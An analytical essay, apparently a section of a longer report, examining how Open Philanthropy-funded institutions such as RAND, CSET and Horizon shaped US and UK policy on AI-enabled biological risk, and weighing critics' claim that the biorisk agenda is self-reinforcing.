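Only Leung and Karnofsky went to work for a developer, and neither is a biosecurity specialist. More people moved between government and the institutes the funder supported. The table leaves out thousands of biodefence officials with no link to the network, so it shows that these routes existed but not how common they were. Biden's other AI officials fit the same pattern. Pirate Wires found that most of the senior ones later went to universities and think tanks, and some to industry.

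Matheny was interested in biological weapons before Open Philanthropy existed, though its money later gave him a bigger platform. RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) recounts that he was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had synthesised the polio virus. He started reading about biotechnology and risk, and wrote to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had been warning about the subject. Marshall invited him to Washington. A few years later Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, to work on detecting biological weapons, and in 2015 he became its director. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) published by Congress also lists Oxford University and the World Bank among his earlier employers.

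Matheny wanted more effective altruists in government. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* quotes his 2017 talk at an effective-altruist conference, where he said that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He also recommended think tanks and government contractors. An anonymous former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had since deliberately placed people who shared his fears about AI. RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny wants a wide range of views and simply encourages talented young people to enter public service. The talk is good evidence of what Matheny hoped for, but not of how he chose staff.

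Alstott, like Matheny, has worked at IARPA, the White House and RAND. His written testimony to the Senate, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), describes a portfolio at IARPA that already combined AI and biosecurity. He had also kept a role in government while at RAND. The official record of the hearing, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), lists him as both a RAND scientist and an expert for the National Science Foundation.

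### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. In 2023, Bordelon reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2023 Matheny joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors.

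Muehlhauser and Matheny already knew each other as funder and grantee. Open Philanthropy's page on the $55 million grant that launched CSET, which Granted AI reproduces, lists Muehlhauser as the investigator. He later recommended AI gifts to RAND that Matheny could spend as he saw fit. In the autumn of 2023, Muehlhauser was recommending gifts to RAND while serving on Anthropic's board, and Matheny was a trustee of the company. RAND said that it had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in Anthropic. Matheny left the trust that December, and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024.

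The ties to OpenAI are looser. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, described the money as support for safety research, not an investment. In 2016, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana.

Muehlhauser and Matheny had both left by May 2025, when Anthropic decided to tighten its safeguards over biology before any other domain. Karnofsky is a closer link to that decision, because he had joined Anthropic's staff earlier that year and worked on its safety policy, but what he argued for inside the company is not public. Directors and trustees have power over a company's general direction, but they don't usually decide whether its testers work on virology or hacking.

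### The gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy's support for RAND grew very quickly after Matheny took over in July 2022.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Technology policy training and a research fund | $5.5 million |
| May 2023 | Biosecurity | $10 million at first, later $16.5 million |
| October 2023 | Training, research, China studies and RAND's graduate school | $10.5 million |
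| After July 2024 | Technology and Security Policy Center | $6 million |
| May 2025 | Emerging technology programmes | $2.5 million |

Bordelon reported the biosecurity gift as $10 million in October 2023. Open Philanthropy listed it at $14 million by May 2024 and later raised the figure in its grants database to $16.5 million. The wording stayed the same, so Open Philanthropy probably added money to one gift and updated the figure. If so, $10 million and $16.5 million were both correct for their dates, and adding them together would count the same money twice.

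The $16 million that Senator Ted Cruz cited in 2024 is the sum of two other gifts, though it could be mistaken for the biosecurity gift. Open Philanthropy lists the first, from April, under risks from advanced AI. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) dates the second, of $10.5 million, to October. Counting the biosecurity gift at its later size, RAND's total from 2023 is $32.5 million.

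The funding continued after it became controversial. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the RAND centre that Alstott directs. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records the most recent gift in the table, and there was another in July 2024.

RAND spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so these gifts never made it as dependent on Open Philanthropy as CSET, which received $97 million from it between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding. Most of RAND's income comes from contracts for particular studies, but Matheny could use the gifts for subjects that no government client had asked about. Snyder-Beattie recommended the biosecurity gift, which paid for training newcomers and for research into the best ways to improve biosecurity.

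In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon describes a recording of an internal meeting at which some RAND employees worried that RAND had become a channel for effective-altruist ideas. He also says that Open Philanthropy's money tended to come with few conditions beyond the area of work, which fits its gifts to RAND. But a funder that chooses the area still has considerable power if nobody else is offering money for a different one.

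### RAND and the executive order

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Until federal guidance was ready, they had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The order gave biology a prominent place, listing it ahead of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. But it did not require developers to run biology tests, only to report any they had done.

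Other provisions created work for people who could assess biological risks. The Department of Energy had to build tools for evaluating AI models for biological and other threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to study how AI might help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and to consult outside evaluators as appropriate. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. Models trained mainly on biological sequences came under the reporting rules at 10²³ computing operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10²⁶. The lower threshold covered some of the biological design tools that tests of chatbots miss. CSET said readers might be surprised to find rules about DNA synthesis in an order on AI.

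RAND staff helped to write some of these provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in the order's fourth section, which contains all the provisions. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, telling Politico that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions and later telling Fox News that its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. The spokesperson also said that Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had "no role" in the order. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had told a RAND meeting a few days before the signing that the organisation's analysis had informed a forthcoming executive action. These statements could both be true if his staff did the work without him, though he apparently knew about their contribution.

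Cruz went further in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott made in his Senate testimony six weeks before the signing.

| Alstott's recommendation | The order |
|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them and check who uses them | Requires reporting, and proposes checks mainly for foreign customers |
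| Require security measures for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Requires developers to report their security measures, at the same threshold |
| Independent assessment, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Requires developers to report their own test results |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing similar in the safety section |
| Identity checks on customers of gene synthesis companies | A framework that encourages customer screening |
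| Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA above a length such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, which suppliers to federally funded researchers must follow |

Cruz's claim is too strong. The order covers five of the six subjects in Alstott's recommendations, mostly in a weaker form, and omits the assessment that would have let the government stop a release. The most striking match is the identical threshold of 10²⁶, which together with Politico's report makes RAND's influence hard to doubt. But Alstott's recommendations do not include the lower threshold for biological models or the clause on reporting biological tests, although his call for safety evaluations may have prompted the clause. Either provision could have come from RAND's unpublished drafts, an official or another adviser.

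In April 2023, the month of RAND's first gift from Open Philanthropy, RAND's Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document wasn't final. The secrecy looks bad, but the order contained no licensing scheme, and Congress did not pass one.

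### What the senators heard

Alstott testified to the Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 that AI models could already help non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND did not announce its first findings on the subject until four weeks later, in a newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (RAND, 2023), where it called the study preliminary.

Bordelon reported that the message "landed with its intended audience", quoting Senator Mitt Romney as saying that the testimony had underscored the fright in his soul. The transcript suggests that the senators were already worried. Before any witness spoke, Romney said that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it, and the chair, Maggie Hassan, warned that AI might help terrorists develop unconventional weapons. Their staff had probably read the written testimony in advance, so the witnesses may still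 have influenced these remarks.

Two of the three witnesses, Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET, came from institutes that Open Philanthropy funded. The third, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had come from the Defense Department's AI centre. He raised biology too, so the concern did not come only from the institutes Open Philanthropy funded. Allen said that the American weapons programme of the Second World War had needed about 4,000 people and $40 million, while Aum Shinrikyo had completed many of the steps with a handful of trained scientists. He blamed falling costs and gene editing more than chatbots.

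Matheny also pressed lawmakers on the same subjects. In 2023 he told the House intelligence committee, in a presentation that RAND published, that synthetic biology and AI were two significant threats to national security. Yassif testified before the House too, but that testimony was prompted by the dispute over where COVID-19 came from and dealt with laboratory accidents and the deliberate misuse of biology.

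In an April 2024 letter posted on Senator Jack Reed's website, senators cited findings by RAND and Gryphon Scientific on AI and biological threats (U.S. Senate, 2024). They also cited the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, so their case didn't depend on the network alone.

### Horizon fellows in Congress

Bordelon found that the three senators leading on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. At least two fellows attended the closed Senate forum with technology executives in September 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting an AI licensing plan, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

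An AI fellow in a senator's office could affect a bill, since Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship mentioned drafting legislation. But neither of the examples connected to biology shows a fellow adding a biological test to a law or a federal programme. Senator Todd Young's fellow was a biosecurity specialist who, according to Young's office, had little to do with AI policy and mostly supported the senator's work on a commission on biotechnology. A fellow at the Commerce Department's export control bureau studied whether controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks.

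The fellows differ in their views and party ties. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also hosted fellows. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. Horizon and Open Philanthropy say they don't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. Even without screening, people who already care about catastrophic risk are more likely to hear of such a fellowship and apply.

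### London

Britain matters at least as much as Washington for biological testing, because its AI Security Institute tests models directly. The British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the institute that November. Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. He gave this one sentence and didn't name any of the researchers.

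People in the network held relevant positions. Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had researched AI governance at Oxford and then worked at OpenAI. Nelson was working on biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the government on both AI and biological risks. But only a shared background connects them to the Taskforce's choice of biology, and the public record apparently contains no British equivalent of RAND's drafts or Alstott's email. Britain also has a state biodefence laboratory at Porton Down, whose scientists could have raised the same concern without help from Oxford.

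### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows in Congress should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He called Horizon's arrangement a conflict of interest that let the AI industry put its own staff into Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group using a separate foundation to supply foreign policy experts.

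Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that the idea that it or its grantees were motivated by money was "misguided". He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies like Anthropic, not small ones. Critics think that licensing would protect the leading companies, because they can afford to comply. This criticism has some merit for biological tests, since a virology study costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. But the order's threshold supports Levine's argument. Alstott described 10²⁶ operations as several times more than any system had used until then, so the threshold was not a concern for small companies in 2023.

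Cruz made the accusation political in his 2024 letters. He told federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he asked RAND to explain its role in the order and name everyone who had worked on it. His letter to Matheny is factually unreliable. In it he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, which it has never been, and described Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic nine months after he had left. He also treated the order largely as a plan for censorship, although its biological provisions have nothing to do with speech. But his request to know who wrote what was reasonable, and a full answer would settle much of the argument.

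The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) provides some better evidence. Papers released under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny, while in the White House, used the 1970 personnel law to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy was then providing almost all of CSET's funding, and Moskovitz had just invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

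Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, which counts in his favor. A nonprofit, by contrast, covers the pay of Horizon's fellows while they work in a public office. It also helps Buchanan's case that his best-known achievement, restricting advanced chip exports to China, was in another field. Anthropic later supported those controls, but so did many people in national security who had no connection to the company.

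Moskovitz had promised in 2023 to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. This largely answers the charge that he was seeking private profit. But the grants are still partly tied to Anthropic's fortunes, because a higher valuation now means more money for the causes he supports. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicts that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Many safety organisations would benefit, including some that test those companies' models.

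The gifts to RAND and Horizon in 2023 totaled about $38 million as first reported, which was not unusual for Washington. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). But lobbyists have to register and ask for meetings, while fellows work inside government offices and experts can send officials drafts. Better disclosure would address most of the concern about this less visible influence without depriving Congress of technical staff, whom both Horizon and its critics agree it badly needs.

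### Which decisions can be traced to a person?

Funding decisions are the easiest to trace with confidence. Open Philanthropy said that Snyder-Beattie recommended RAND's biosecurity gift and that Muehlhauser was responsible for the main AI gifts. Matheny then decided how to use them. These decisions paid for research and training that could later affect tests, but none of them set a test.

There is good evidence that RAND influenced the fourth section of Biden's order as a whole, but little evidence of its effect on individual clauses. Alstott and his colleagues supplied drafts, and a number from his testimony appears in the final text. An AI researcher quoted by Politico, in a passage that Liberty Nation reproduces, objected that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions instead of helping the White House with its own priorities. If that is right, RAND did more than edit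 the wording. But without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether RAND proposed the biological reporting clause, strengthened it or found it already there.

The order's later history also complicates the idea that biology became a priority because it had well-placed allies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and his administration did not much like effective altruists. In April 2026 the administration changed a plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of the federal AI testing centre (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*). Yet it kept the rule that federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, and tried to strengthen it.

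The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says this rule was one of its main recommendations for Trump's AI Action Plan. Open Philanthropy has long been one of the Center's main funders, so the network's influence could have survived a hostile change of government. But the Center also says that parts of the provision repeat an order Trump had already issued.

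## Is the agenda self-reinforcing, as critics say?

Critics often describe the network's work on AI and biology as a loop, in which fear of AI-assisted weapons pays for the evidence that supports the fear. Set out in order, the charge makes six claims:

1. A large funder already believes that AI-assisted biological weapons are a grave danger.
2. It gives money to people who agree.
3. Those people run studies that could not have shown the danger to be small.
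4. Policy papers cite the studies as evidence.
5. Governments act on the papers, which creates demand for more tests.
6. People then treat the demand for tests as proof that the danger is real.

The agenda is self-reinforcing only if all of these are true. A funder with strong beliefs does little harm if its grantees run fair tests, and a bad study matters little if nobody acts on it. The critics could be right even if everyone involved is honest, and the danger may still be real, since people can believe something true for poor reasons.

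### Does Open Philanthropy pay people who agree with it?

Nobody disputes that Open Philanthropy believes in its biosecurity work. It ranked biosecurity first among catastrophic risks in 2015 and has always been open about its reasons. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Bordelon's December 2023 Politico article, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, responded to the complaint that it funds speculation. He said critics had called its pandemic work speculative too, until COVID-19 arrived, and that data on potential catastrophes is "inherently limited because they haven't happened yet".

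It is reasonable for funders to support people who share their convictions, but this could also let a mistaken conviction last for a long time. Few people would object to a cancer charity funding people who think cancer is dangerous, because anyone can count the deaths. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that funders of work on rare, extreme risks get almost no such feedback. These funders can't observe the catastrophes they prevented, so they judge grants by indirect signs, and their choice of signs depends on what they already believed. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk at $330 million by 2023 and mention a criticism that AI safety is close to a monoculture.

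The evidence that funders choose people who already agree with them, or that their money makes people agree, is mostly testimony. Bordelon spoke to more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers, several of whom stayed anonymous because groups linked to effective altruism fund their organisations. Two biosecurity researchers said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk. Another said that Washington had skipped "the body of risk research that asks, 'Is there risk?'" Only Nancy Connell described pressure inside a grantee under her own name, and the Center for Health Security denies her allegation.

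Bordelon gives no example of a researcher who lost a grant for being sceptical, so the fear of losing one is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy would behave, though it is better evidence of how researchers behave. If sceptics keep quiet to protect their budgets, outsiders will overestimate how much researchers agree, even if the funder would never have punished anyone.

Some of the largest grantees don't fit the critics' charge very well. The Center for Health Security told Politico that it had recently held only one meeting on AI and biotechnology, and that Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for it. Open Philanthropy had by then funded the Center for seven years, so if the funding was meant to raise alarm about AI, it had little effect. A few months after RAND accepted Open Philanthropy's gifts, Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, publicly called the philosophical debates around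 effective altruism a distraction for AI policy, VentureBeat reported. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that many of its AI policy grantees don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

### 1a3orn's audit of one policy paper

The fullest version of the charge is *Propaganda or Science*, a November 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The essay is about the proposal to restrict open models, whose *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. 1a3orn thinks anyone who wants such restrictions on biological grounds has to show at least two things.

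The *principle of substitution* essentially requires evidence of uplift, meaning that a model provides information people couldn't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if people can read the same explanation in an encyclopedia. The *blocker principle* requires evidence that a lack of such information is what stops people. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. 1a3orn argues that if knowledge made up only 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a language model could remove only that 0.1 percent.

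The arithmetic is a little too reassuring, because the effects of obstacles multiply instead of adding up. Suppose that one person in 1,000 could do the practical work and that half of those people could find the information. Perfect information would then double the number of capable people, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, though that number might still be tiny. The blocker principle is sound insofar as it requires finding out how many people each obstacle stops.

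1a3orn then followed every biology citation in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from GovAI, the policy institute where Righetti works. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly.

Some citations were to background papers, including two on AI agents in chemistry that barely discussed policy. Others were to material from AI companies. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could re-engineer some compounds that were already available online, which is little evidence that it helps more than internet access does. Anthropic's material was the strongest. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its models, and Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than internet access alone. It judged the effect small but growing, and thought it could become a real danger within two to three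 years. 1a3orn counted this as some evidence, but Anthropic had published the conclusion without the data, so outsiders could not tell, for instance, whether the experts had also spent 150 hours using a search engine.

The scientific citations led to two works. In a 2023 paper on language models and biological design tools, Jonas Sandbrink left open whether chatbots taught dangerous biology any better than search engines did, called the risks largely speculative, and asked for careful experiments. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* reported an experiment by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, two of them at SecureBio. Three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots named some viruses and outlined how to obtain one. No group used only a search engine, and the paper didn't discuss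 how much the students could have found that way.

GovAI's paper cited this experiment twice. Sandbrink's paper, a statement from the think-tank project Helena Biosecurity, and the Center for AI Safety's overview of AI risks also cited it. A reader who saw all four might think several groups had reached the same conclusion independently, when they were partly relying on the same uncontrolled experiment.

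A second SecureBio study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, came out while 1a3orn was writing. In it, people with some university biology used two versions of Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, to plan how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had removed the safeguards from one version and trained it further on virology papers. Participants found several of the necessary steps but not all. The researchers had found every step in published sources, but again they had no comparison group of novices with only a search engine.

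1a3orn concluded that, apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, nothing in this trail of evidence could have shown that open models are fine. That is slightly too strong, because both studies would have shown it if the chatbots had given nonsensical answers, and the participants in the second study did get stuck. But neither study could detect a chatbot that gave good answers but was no more useful than a search engine, which was the possibility policymakers most needed to rule out.

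1a3orn also looked up who had funded the organisations and people in the trail.

| Recipient | Part in the trail | Open Philanthropy funding, by 1a3orn's figures |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the first SecureBio study | At least $4 million |
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the first study | About $1.4 million |
| Helena | Its statement cited the first study | $500,000 |
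| Jonas Sandbrink | Wrote a paper that GovAI cited | $77,000 |

These sums come to about $11 million, less than the "tens of millions" total that 1a3orn gives. GovAI and the Center for AI Safety, which work on much more than biology, received $9 million of that. The table shows that one funder supported almost everyone in the trail, but it doesn't show that the funder paid $11 million for claims about bioweapons.

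1a3orn's essay offers two explanations. The innocent one is that Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, its grantees unfortunately left out the comparison group, and policy papers then unintentionally overstated the results. The other is that Open Philanthropy got the science it wanted, just good enough for a footnote in a paper that already favoured a ban. 1a3orn allows that the truth might lie somewhere in between.

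### How the authors and grantees replied

A co-author of the second study replied under the essay, agreeing that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it "for various reasons". The co-author also agreed that without one, the paper couldn't show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but said that the paper's main claim was about future models and still stood.

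The author argued that a language model is useful as a cheap expert, not as a library. New members of a biology laboratory mostly ask senior colleagues questions such as how to check whether an experiment has worked, and a model can increasingly answer these. The author asked sceptics whether they would also bet that language models would have no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years and, if not, what made weapons different.

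This is a good question, but it supports a broader conclusion than the SecureBio authors wanted. 1a3orn replied that a tutor in ordinary biotechnology would be nearly as useful to an attacker as one that discussed weapons, so restricting the second kind would achieve little. In the same essay, 1a3orn also imagines a world where nobody invented good internet search until 2020. The SecureBio argument about ease of access would apply almost word for word to search engines in that world, and few people would accept it as grounds for banning them.

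Moving the claim to future models makes it harder to refute with an experiment on current ones. Not everyone had presented the work as a claim about future models, either. A commenter said that a researcher on the study had been asserting that week that the release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth. Critics had also objected that the researchers trained the model on virology papers and then blamed it for the knowledge it contained. The revised study stated that this training had made no real difference, but according to 1a3orn it described no experiment comparing the model with and without it.

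GovAI's paper had a better defence. In a footnote, it said that it did not claim existing models were "already too risky" and that it made no prediction about the next generation. It wanted developers to assess the risk and be willing to hold a model back. 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to this distinction, but complained that the paper warned about models indefinitely far in the future while proposing policies that would start soon.

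1a3orn's choice of paper was also open to criticism. The essay treated the paper as representative partly because four people in AI policy had praised it, but a commenter replied that all four were co-authors. One co-author added that their posts had mostly said they were pleased to have contributed, but still thought the criticism of the biological citations was valid.

Others defended the funder. Someone who had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that the funder had requested, a set of case studies on standards. They suspected that researchers chose biology because it looked exciting to the AI safety community. One employee's memory is weak evidence, but the account is plausible. If it is right, the funder is less responsible for the research being one-sided, though the research is still just as one-sided.

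Open Philanthropy had also funded sceptical research. 1a3orn's source for the view that knowledge isn't the main obstacle was a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded. Open Philanthropy also funded a paper that argued AI was not an important contributor to biological risk, because it did little to help with the practical work of testing and delivering a weapon. These papers are strong evidence against the idea that the funder paid for only one conclusion. But 1a3orn could find no mention of the Future of Humanity Institute paper on the main effective-altruist forums or on the institute's own website, and GovAI's readers would not have found it by following citations. If sceptical work was filtered out, this may have happened more through what people chose to read and cite than through what anyone paid for.

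The most awkward reply came from a SecureBio employee, who said that people in the field had often formed their views partly from information too hazardous to publish. The employee admitted that someone who had misread a secret example would still be wrong. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret information must be faultless in the reasoning it does show, explain what evidence would change its mind, and pay critics it trusts to examine the rest. That seems right, and neither SecureBio study met that standard.

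### From policy papers to tests and back

By the end of 2024, the warnings had reached governments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by researchers at several universities and AI companies, lists some of the results: the American and British AI safety institutes were testing AI models for biological risks, as were developers, and President Biden's executive order singled out biological threats.

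The timing doesn't fit a simple loop, however. Anthropic's experts had already done their 150 hours of testing when the order came out, and the order required developers only to report such tests, not to run them. Policymakers also resisted the demand that most worried 1a3orn. A commenter on the essay thought it quite possible that the government would ban open models stronger than GPT-4 within two years because of biological risk. No such ban followed in the United States, and much stronger models are now free to download. In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu, co-chair of the House task force on AI, told Politico that he "would need to know what is the threat" before he could legislate. The task force's chair, Jay Obernolte, called licensing the wrong path.

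In some cases, people have clearly treated official concern as evidence. Helena's statement mostly cited UN papers, executive orders, testimony and proposed regulations. 1a3orn commented that such a document shows that people are worried, not that they are right to be. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 policy paper, *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, introduces the threats by pointing out that the executive order explicitly outlines them, though the paper also gives technical examples. RAND staff had helped to draft that order, so it was not fully independent confirmation of the network's concerns.

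Something similar happened to the precautionary decisions of 2025. Anthropic has explained that it first concentrated its tests on biological weapons because the consequences could be so bad. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, examined whether such tests measure what an amateur could do. As scores rose, Anthropic tightened its safeguards on the grounds that "We cannot rule it out". That describes what the company knows, but it is easy to retell as a discovery. In Lawfare, the researcher who had led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities wrote that the industry's early warning system "has now been triggered". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its October update, more cautiously called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested".

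Still, the scores rose because the models had improved. Funding and citations can determine which skills people test and how much alarm a result causes, but they can't make a model better at virology.

The closest case to a complete loop involves forecasts. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute later ran the survey that produced the forecast of a fivefold rise in epidemic risk, using SecureBio's virology test as the yardstick. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, cited the result when it asked other donors to fund AI safety. The same funder had therefore supported both the forecasters and the test, and then used the result in its own appeal. But the people surveyed were free to answer that nothing would change. Open Philanthropy had also made its grants just after the institute's first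 large tournament, in which the best generalist forecasters put the risk of human extinction well below the specialists' estimates, which suggests that it was not only looking for support for its own views.

### Critics with other complaints

Not all critics are making 1a3orn's argument, and some of their objections would stand even if the biological danger were real.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, does make it, more bluntly. She told Politico that one of the Open Philanthropy-funded studies had found only "stuff that you can literally Google and find online". She also thinks that the fixation on catastrophe draws lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science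 fiction" and asked how likely any of it was. He worries that Congress will pass one big AI law and then lose interest, so a wrong choice of subject could last for years. Both have a rival programme to promote. Raji studies the harm AI does to marginalised people, and Venkatasubramanian helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That gives them a stake in the argument, though nobody has documented a financial one.

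Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the attention to weapons of mass destruction has hidden a danger that already exists. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) describe how armed forces use commercial AI models for surveillance and for choosing targets. The executive order's very high computing thresholds effectively exempted these uses from reporting. *Mind the Gap* attributes such rules largely to hypothetical fears about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because this objection is to the order's priorities, a good trial showing that chatbots help novices would not answer it. Khlaaf repeated the broader complaint in 2026, saying in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policy had always concentrated on distant catastrophes at the expense of harm from today's AI, such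 as ordinary chatbot errors.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who left effective altruism, disputes the worldview behind the agenda. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued that the pursuit of human-level AI grew out of a family of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, with roots in eugenics. Their paper may help explain why some donors care so much about extinction. But a belief's history is poor evidence about its truth, so the paper can't show whether a chatbot helps anyone grow a virus.

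Technology investors have made the crudest accusation, that AI companies encourage fear to get rules that only they can afford to follow. Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, argued in 2023 that sincere believers in AI risk were lending legitimacy to companies that wanted protection from competitors. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Both were talking about AI rules in general, for which biology is one of several justifications. Investors in start-ups and open models would profit from lighter rules, just as the leading companies might profit from heavier ones, so their motives don't show which side is right.

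The same goes for some corporate critics. Cohere and AI21 Labs, whose founders played down the danger of stolen or open model weights in interviews with VentureBeat, compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. IBM, which also sells AI, lobbied against rules for the most advanced models, and Obernolte's doubts followed months of conversations with IBM and its allies, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. By 2024 the network had to compete with other lobbyists for influence in Washington.

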